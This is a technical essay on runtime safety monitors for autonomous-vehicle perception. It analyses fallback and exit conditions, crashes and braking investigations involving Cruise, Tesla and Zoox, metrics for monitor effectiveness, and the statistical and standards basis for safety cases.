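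Once the car has stopped, it can ask a remote operator for help. The operator needs camera views of the car's surroundings, and the car needs to have stopped somewhere safe. A stopped robotaxi can also block a road. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that by the autumn of 2023, emergency responders in San Francisco had made dozens of complaints about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. Remote help is too slow to replace braking. In the San Francisco crash, remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car in the running example would reach the object in 3 seconds.

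The last option is to hand over to a human in the car. Perception must recognise the problem early enough for the person to look up, understand the scene and brake. In the running example, braking at 7 m/s² has to begin within about 1.6 seconds of the first detection, so a driver who takes 2 seconds to start braking is too late. Uber's operator in Tempe got her only alert 0.2 seconds before impact. A robotaxi may have nobody to hand over to. If there is someone, the car should slow down while it waits for them to respond.

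### When may the car drive on?

If the car leaves the fallback as soon as the alarm clears, it may alternate between braking and driving on. For example, the object's label holds for three frames and the car speeds up, then the label flickers and the car brakes again. Control engineers call this chattering, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives two common remedies, which can be combined.

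One remedy is a minimum dwell time. In the design by Jäger and colleagues, the high-performance controller regains control only if its next action is safe and a set time has passed since the switch. The other remedy is hysteresis. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies it to the safety margin rather than the confidence score, so the main controller resumes only when the system is well inside the region where the fallback works.

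A dwell time can be wasteful if the car keeps braking throughout. One second of braking at 7 m/s² slows the car by 25 km/h. Once the alarm has cleared, the car could instead hold its current speed until the dwell time ends.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) looks ahead instead. The system leaves the fallback only if a new alarm is unlikely for at least *m* time steps. One of its conditions is

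*h* ≥ *m* × *η* × |*ḣ*|

where *h* is the safety margin, *ḣ* is how fast the margin is changing and *η* is the length of a time step. For the car, *h* can be the distance to the object minus the distance needed to stop.

Suppose the car begins braking gently as soon as it detects the object. After 1.3 seconds it is travelling at 17 m/s with the object 35.5 m ahead. It needs 25.7 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 9.8 m. Driving on at 17 m/s would use up 1.7 m of that margin per frame. The car may therefore drive on if *m* is 5, which requires 8.5 m, but not if *m* is 10, which requires 17 m.

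While the car is still braking gently, the margin shrinks by only about 0.9 m per frame. If the formula uses that rate, the car could leave the fallback even with *m* set to 10, and the alarm would return about half a second later.

The 2022 paper treats the exit condition as a matter of convenience rather than safety, because the switch fires again if the system leaves the fallback too early. That holds only while the switch can still detect the danger. When an object disappears from the detector's output, perhaps because it is now too close for the sensors, a margin calculated from detected objects suddenly looks large. The car should therefore need positive evidence before it drives on, such as a track leading away from its path or a sensor view of empty road where the object was.

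### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence of events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using an external investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

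| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi drops her track, though it still detects her now and then |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 6.6 m ahead; it is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | Its collision check predicts an impact with unclassified "occupied space" |
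| −0.25 | It sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph |

Part of the fallback worked as intended. The software could not identify what was in the space ahead, but treated it as a possible person and braked, although too late. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". However, the recorded speeds show that it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her, and that the hard braking came afterwards. According to the investigation, the car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

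A milder response several seconds earlier could also have helped. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time she was in front of it because it predicted that she would be clear of its lane when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that if the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, she would have landed 13 m ahead of it instead of 6.6 m, and it would have had more than a second to start braking.

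The car dragged the woman because it moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping. Cruise had programmed it to stay where it was after some collisions and pull over after others, including side impacts. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact. The car requested remote help but didn't wait for an answer, and it was already moving when staff connected. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a trapped pedestrian. A response to wheel slip ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 m).

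Pulling over was meant as a safety measure. The industry calls its goal a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. He argues that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. This would have prevented the dragging without any improvement in perception, provided that the rule covered every collision that might involve a person. A rule limited to frontal impacts would have failed because the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, which is also why it pulled over.

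California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

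NHTSA closed its own investigation of Cruise on 14 January 2025. By then the company had ceased business operations, and none of its driverless software was running on public roads. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which involved injuries.

### Braking for nothing

Needless braking has led to two other NHTSA investigations. One concerned Tesla's driver-assistance features, which leave a person in charge. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022, after more than 300 owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. It eventually covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from the manufacturer, with some overlap.

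At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not mean that no defect exists. The record is reassuring about brief needless braking, but drivers typically cut the braking short by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

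On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist in the next lane, and a motorcycle trying to overtake ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, another Zoox test car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle coming up fast behind it and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it. Zoox reported that both cars had a safety driver on board, but this didn't prevent either crash.

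NHTSA opened an investigation into 258 Zoox vehicles on 10 May 2024. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) concludes that Zoox cars contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users and that three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox told the agency that neither fault was a defect, because the consequences were mild and unlikely, but it filed a recall on 13 March 2025. It had finished updating its driverless cars on 7 November 2024 and reported no repeat of either fault after 28 April 2024. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025.

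In both crashes that Zoox describes, the cyclist and the motorcycle were real. The software wrongly predicted what would happen next, so a stricter test of whether an object exists would not have prevented the braking.

### How sensitive should the monitor be?

These cases give engineers reasons both for and against immediate braking. IoT World Today's *Investigators Demand More Info on Amazon's Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes a letter to Zoox in which NHTSA worried most about road users behind the car, who can't anticipate sudden braking. A company with frequent false alarms has a strong reason to suppress them, as Uber did with its one-second delay. Koopman sees the Cruise crash as evidence for braking sooner, since about half a second passed between the woman entering the lane and the command to brake.

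Zoox has had both problems. Eight days after NHTSA closed the case about needless braking, a Zoox robotaxi was in the Las Vegas collision that led the company to issue a recall for overconfident predictions. The filings don't link that fault to the earlier braking fix, so the timing doesn't prove that the fix caused it.

*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor whose sensitivity engineers can adjust. It calculates every position the car could reach in the next 3 seconds, given the uncertainty about where it is now, and brakes if any of them overlaps with where a pedestrian could be. An overlap doesn't prove that a collision is coming, so some of this braking is needless. Assuming less uncertainty shrinks the sets of predicted positions and avoids some false alarms, but the car then falls outside its predicted set more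 often. For predictions 5 seconds ahead, the largest sets contained the car's actual position about 97% of the time and the smallest about 92%.

In indoor tests by Du and colleagues, a small electric car drove past a pedestrian walking near its lane and braked for one about to cross. The tests covered only cases in which the system had correctly predicted where the pedestrian was going. The monitor has two modes, normal driving and braking to a stop, so making it more sensitive reduces missed hazards but causes more full stops.

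The main answer to this dilemma is to stage the response, so that weak evidence triggers a mild action and only strong evidence, or a lack of time, triggers a severe one. This helps because the less harm a needless action does, the lower the probability at which it is worth taking. If hitting a real obstacle is as bad as 99 needless hard stops, hard braking is worthwhile once the probability of an obstacle reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If one needless hard stop is as bad as ten needless gentle slowdowns, gentle braking is worthwhile from 1/(1 + 990), or about 0.1%. A single threshold would be too high for gentle braking or too low for hard braking. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of gentle braking, because it assumes that slowing down prevents the collision, when it mostly gives the car more time to decide.

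Engineers can also make the change gradual. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the all-or-nothing switch with a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs:

*C* = *W*₁ × *C*₁ + *W*₂ × *C*₂

Here *C*₁ is the command from the complex controller and *C*₂ is the command from the trusted controller. If the complex controller commands a constant speed and the trusted controller commands braking at 7 m/s², a weight of 0.43 on the trusted controller gives braking at 3 m/s². Averaging the commands is reasonable for braking but dangerous for steering. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers the car straight into it.

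The evidence that staging works on the road is indirect. The gaps a following driver needs, 30 m in one case and 6 m in the other, follow from simple mechanics but depend on the assumed reaction time. The contrast between Tesla's many brief slowdowns with no known collision and Zoox's hard braking with four collisions also suggests that staging helps. This comparison is weak because the cars, the roads and the role of the driver all differed, and some of the Tesla slowdowns may have been sharp. Losing 20 mph in one second takes a deceleration of almost 9 m/s², compared with only 1.5 m/s² for losing 10 mph in three seconds.

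Staging also makes it harder to keep the monitor simple, because each stage needs its own trigger, deadline and exit condition, and engineers have to verify every transition between stages. And some hazards leave no time for stages. When the woman in San Francisco landed 6.6 m ahead of the Cruise car, the car had to brake as hard as it could immediately, and only a lower speed beforehand would have given it more options.

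## How well do these monitors work in tests, and how much can a safety case rely on them?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who relies on a monitor in that argument has to show how many dangerous errors it catches and misses, and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

### Three measures of a monitor

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation the system loses because of the monitor.

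In the simplest version, all wrong outputs count as equally dangerous and all needless rejections as equally costly. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and handles 100 of them wrongly. The monitor flags 70 of those 100, but also rejects 90 of the 900 that the network handled correctly. All three measures divide by the total number of images:

- Safety gain: 70/1,000 = 0.07
- Residual hazard: 30/1,000 = 0.03
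- Availability cost: 90/1,000 = 0.09

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.10, the network's error rate without the monitor. A gain of 0.07 is therefore good for this network but would be poor for one that is wrong half the time. Dividing the gain by the error rate shows that the monitor catches 70% of errors. Dividing the availability cost by the share of outputs that are correct shows that the monitor rejects 10% of correct outputs.

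Comparing these two percentages shows whether the monitor does better than chance. It flags 160 images in all. Flagging 160 at random would catch about 16% of the errors and reject about 16% of the correct outputs.

A plain confidence threshold can easily beat chance on familiar images. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on CIFAR-10, the threshold for a 1% target error had a safety gain of about 0.06, a residual hazard of 0.01 and an availability cost of 0.16. It rejected almost nine in ten wrong labels and about one in six correct ones.

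Errors on the road are rarely equally dangerous, so the general version of the measures replaces the counts with scores for the consequences of each output. The developer has to decide in advance which errors matter.

### Counting accidents instead of errors

That choice can completely change how good a monitor looks. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency braking relied on a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or the detector's boxes changed implausibly between frames.

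| What the test counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detector error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time the car spends stopped | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When assessed frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors with little downside. But accidents happened in 15% of runs without the monitor, and it prevented only half of them while cutting the car's availability by 80%.

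The availability cost is so high partly because one alarm ended the run, and the researchers counted the car as stopped for all the remaining frames. A real car could drive on after a few seconds. The test also overstates how well the monitor prevents collisions, because the simulated car stopped instantly. A real car might brake for the same alarm and still hit the pedestrian.

A monitor's false alarms can also do harm. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone from a camera image. The monitor flagged about 80% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the total hazard, because rejecting a safe zone may leave the drone with nowhere better to land. Similarly, a false alarm could make a car brake hard unnecessarily. Ferreira and colleagues therefore emphasize testing a monitor within the whole system, for example by running the same scenarios with and without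 it.

### Three kinds of monitor on runway images

The most direct recent comparison comes from aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a detector that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The detector is a small version of YOLOv5, from the same family as many driving detectors, but a runway image contains one large object and no pedestrians.

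The researchers built a monitor of each kind:

- **Operating conditions:** It checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the approach path that the system was designed for.
- **Unusual inputs:** It measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- **Model behaviour:** It reads numbers from the detector's last layer before the output and compares them with the numbers from correct detections in training.

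The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. The detector erred on 20.2% of the images, either missing the runway or placing a box that did not overlap a real one closely enough. The last two columns of the table follow from the three measures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
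|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from all three together is not far below the sum of the separate gains. However, the last two columns show that the monitors of operating conditions and unusual inputs rejected correct outputs almost as often as wrong ones. Together, the three monitors rejected about 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41%.

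Only the monitor of model behaviour clearly did better than chance, and it still missed four in five errors. The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its design limits rather than to find errors. But a safety case can't rely on it to catch many errors either. The researchers conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

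### Results on driving images

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied the same measures to road scenes from BDD100K. It trained several simple monitors to use conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to predict whether a YOLOv5 detector would miss an object. It compared them with a monitor that raised alarms at random.

The random monitor had a safety gain of 0.20 and an availability cost of 0.24. A decision tree, which classifies images by a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 0.19 and 0.21. The paper's own monitor, based on fuzzy rules that people can read, had an availability cost of only 0.01, but its safety gain was 0.02. These values may be unreliable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the total ranges from 0.40 to 0.47.

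The paper also reports results for only the misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. A neural network caught about 85% of them, with an availability cost of 0.77, while the fuzzy monitor caught none. Darkness and low contrast are evidently poor predictors of whether the detector will miss a particular object.

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the objects themselves for changing labels. Standard trackers match only objects of the same class, so when the label in the running example changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", they report that a pedestrian has vanished and a cyclist has appeared. The monitor matches objects by position, regardless of class, and then compares their classes. It would flag the object after 0.1 seconds.

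Matching by position can mix up neighbouring objects, so the monitor allows several possible matches and raises no alarm if any of them has the original class. This avoids false alarms in crowds, but the monitor can miss the change if the relabelled pedestrian is walking next to another pedestrian.

A second part of the monitor checks for objects that vanish. It divides the image into regions and records, from the training labels, how objects of each class moved between regions over a few frames and how large they appeared. A lorry that disappears at the edge of the image matches this record, but one that disappears in the middle of the road probably doesn't, so the monitor reports an abnormal loss. The monitor also uses the record to flag a pedestrian in any region where the training data never had one. The detection might be an error, but it might also be a person lying in the road, so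 the car shouldn't ignore it.

Chen and colleagues report that their monitor filters out problematic detections on KITTI with an 84% success rate, at about 20 frames per second. The three measures can't be calculated from this single rate because they require separate counts of missed errors and needless alarms. The monitor also flags every change of label, so the car would still need a timeout to determine which changes it should respond to.

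### The plain threshold as a baseline

Researchers have long compared new monitors with a threshold on the top softmax score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. Recent work on driving often starts from this baseline's known weaknesses. *LFA* (2026) cites its poor calibration, and *TRIM* (2026) notes that an object the detector misses has no score to check. Both papers develop monitors that use the detector's internal signals instead.

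These are good reasons to look for something better, but they don't show that an internal monitor catches more errors than a threshold does. Dario and colleagues describe the softmax threshold without testing it, so their results can't show which catches more errors on runway images. A developer considering a more elaborate monitor should run the plain threshold on the same driving data, with both set to reject the same share of correct outputs. If the elaborate monitor doesn't catch clearly more errors, it isn't worth the extra verification work.

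### Checking a plan against its explanation

Some new driving models produce a short explanation with each planned path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead". In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (August 2026) examined whether a monitor could use this text to check the path. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged them by hand.

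A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they misdescribed the scene. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In the remaining 100 cases, the path contradicted the explanation 26 times. Nine of these 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those nine contradicted their explanations.

If a monitor flagged exactly those 26 paths, its safety gain would be 0.07, its residual hazard 0.02 and its availability cost 0.19. It would catch 78% of the unsafe paths and reject 21% of the safe ones, which is much better than chance. But with only nine unsafe paths, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 40% to 97%.

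The automated monitors were less accurate than the human judges. The best version described the path relative to the lanes on the map and reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the language model used as the judge. Yu and colleagues report that false alarms were common. People had also removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, which would not be possible in a moving car.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

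The rate of unflagged errors is the network's error rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses an error:

unflagged errors = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *e* is the error rate and *c* is the monitor's coverage, the share of errors it catches. In the example with 1,000 images, the residual hazard is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

Coverage has to be measured only on the network's actual errors. The monitor in the example gives the right verdict on 880 of the 1,000 images, so it is 88% accurate. Using the remaining 12% as the chance of missing an error would give an unflagged error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 3%. The mistake gets worse as the network improves, because more of the test then consists of correct outputs, which can't be used to measure missed errors.

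Averaging over all driving conditions can also hide a weakness that the network and the monitor share. Suppose a car drives in fog 5% of the time. Its network is wrong on 1% of objects in clear weather and 20% in fog, and the monitor misses 10% of those errors in clear weather and 80% in fog. The overall error rate is 1.95%, and the monitor's miss rate averaged over driving time is 13.5%. Multiplying the two gives an estimated rate of undetected errors of 0.26%. The true rate is about 0.9%, because just over half of the errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses most of them.

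A confidence threshold is especially vulnerable to this problem, since the network that makes the error also produces the score. The monitor of model behaviour in the runway study has a similar weakness. Dario and colleagues added corruptions such as fog and blur to the images. With severe noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the detector finds, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway.

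The monitor that flags unusual inputs doesn't depend on the detector. With severe noise it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, which is reasonable when the camera is badly degraded. In light fog it caught 37% of the errors and rejected 41% of the correct outputs, which is slightly worse than chance.

In a small experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor also worked better when it was independent of the classifier, though still not well. They changed the lighting in CIFAR-10 images and compared two versions of the monitor. The version that used internal signals from the classifier caught 23% of the classifier's errors but also rejected 23% of its correct labels, so it did no better than chance. The version that used signals from a separate network caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct labels.

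### When the network is retrained

A monitor with its own sensor can still become less useful when the driving network changes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it as training progressed. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used lidar and no machine learning, and braked when an obstacle was too close.

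The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. Then they replayed every run that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last 2 seconds before the crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions in the scenarios with extra vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
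| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

On its own, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent.

A developer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it was the same for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over all traffic levels. The simulation gave 0.174.

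Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't generalise to real cars, which crash far less often. The study shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, but the test design made it impossible for the monitor to cause one. With braking disabled, it raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of frames, or two to six frames a minute, and some of those alarms could cause rear-end collisions on a real road.

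After each retraining, the developer has to test the network and the monitor together again, which is expensive. Retesting matters even more for a confidence threshold than for a lidar monitor, because retraining can also change what a confidence score of 0.7 means.

### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a monitor passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

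(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

To measure a monitor's coverage, the share of the network's errors that it catches, each trial must be an actual error. If the network mislabels one object in 1,000, collecting 3,000 errors takes 3 million labelled objects. If the monitor catches all 3,000, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most one error in 1,000. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of errors tested, or one in 640.

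In this example, an error rate of one in 1,000 times a miss rate of one in 1,000 gives one unflagged error per million objects. Showing this by testing the network and the monitor separately took 3 million objects. Testing them together on 3 million objects without an unflagged error would have shown the same thing. Separate testing saves effort only if engineers provoke errors more often than they occur naturally, for instance by adding fog in a simulator. They must then show that the monitor catches natural errors as often as provoked ones.

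The trials must also be independent, so the 3,000 frames from five minutes of one drive don't count as 3,000 trials.

### What operational records have to contain

Cars on the road produce far more data than tests do, but a safety case can use that data only if the records are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies this for a monitor that either allows or stops a planned action. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the few beliefs about the software that an assessor can justify and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the data.

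In their example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars almost three years of continuous driving at 10 decisions per second. Then it fails once. The question is how many more failure-free decisions would restore the assessor's 95% confidence in the level of reliability the record supported before the failure.

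The required number is on the order of 10 billion if the record shows only that a failure occurred, and about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many, if it shows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm. With weaker starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving is enough.

A more detailed record can make the assessor less confident in a monitor. Belief in a good monitor may rest on the assumption that it almost never makes one kind of error, and that assumption no longer holds if the record shows exactly that error. A record that lists only "failure" leaves open that it was the other kind, so the calculation comes out too optimistic. The targets in the example are illustrative, but in practice records should list misses and false alarms separately.

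If the monitor stops the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the simulation may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. Confidence first rises with each failure-free decision but eventually falls. A very long run without failures can mean that the monitor is reliable or that the car has been driving in easy conditions that tend to persist.

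### What the standards ask for

The main functional-safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with components that malfunction. A classifier that hesitates between pedestrian and cyclist isn't malfunctioning in that sense. As Salako and Muhammad summarise them, three other standards cover cases like this:

- ISO 21448, published in 2022, asks developers to argue that the car avoids unreasonable risk from functions that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. It calls for measures in design and testing, and for further activities once the car is in service.
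- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI and gives guidance on building convincing safety claims about them.
- UL 4600, which they cite in its 2022 edition, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind the safety claims for an autonomous vehicle. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that it mentions the need to calibrate confidence scores.

A safety case's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* works through a case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, using Salay and colleagues' template. In this example, the detector misses an object in about 23% of frames, the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 m, and every miss leads to a crash. At 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, this comes to one crash every 2.2 km.

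A car that crashed in 23% of approaches would be too dangerous to put on the road, but that figure is based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a single missed frame causes a crash. Salay and colleagues assumed that a crash requires at least 14 misses, treated the misses as independent, and calculated a crash in about 0.01% of approaches. The two analyses used different detectors and data, but most of the gap comes from their assumptions about how long misses last.
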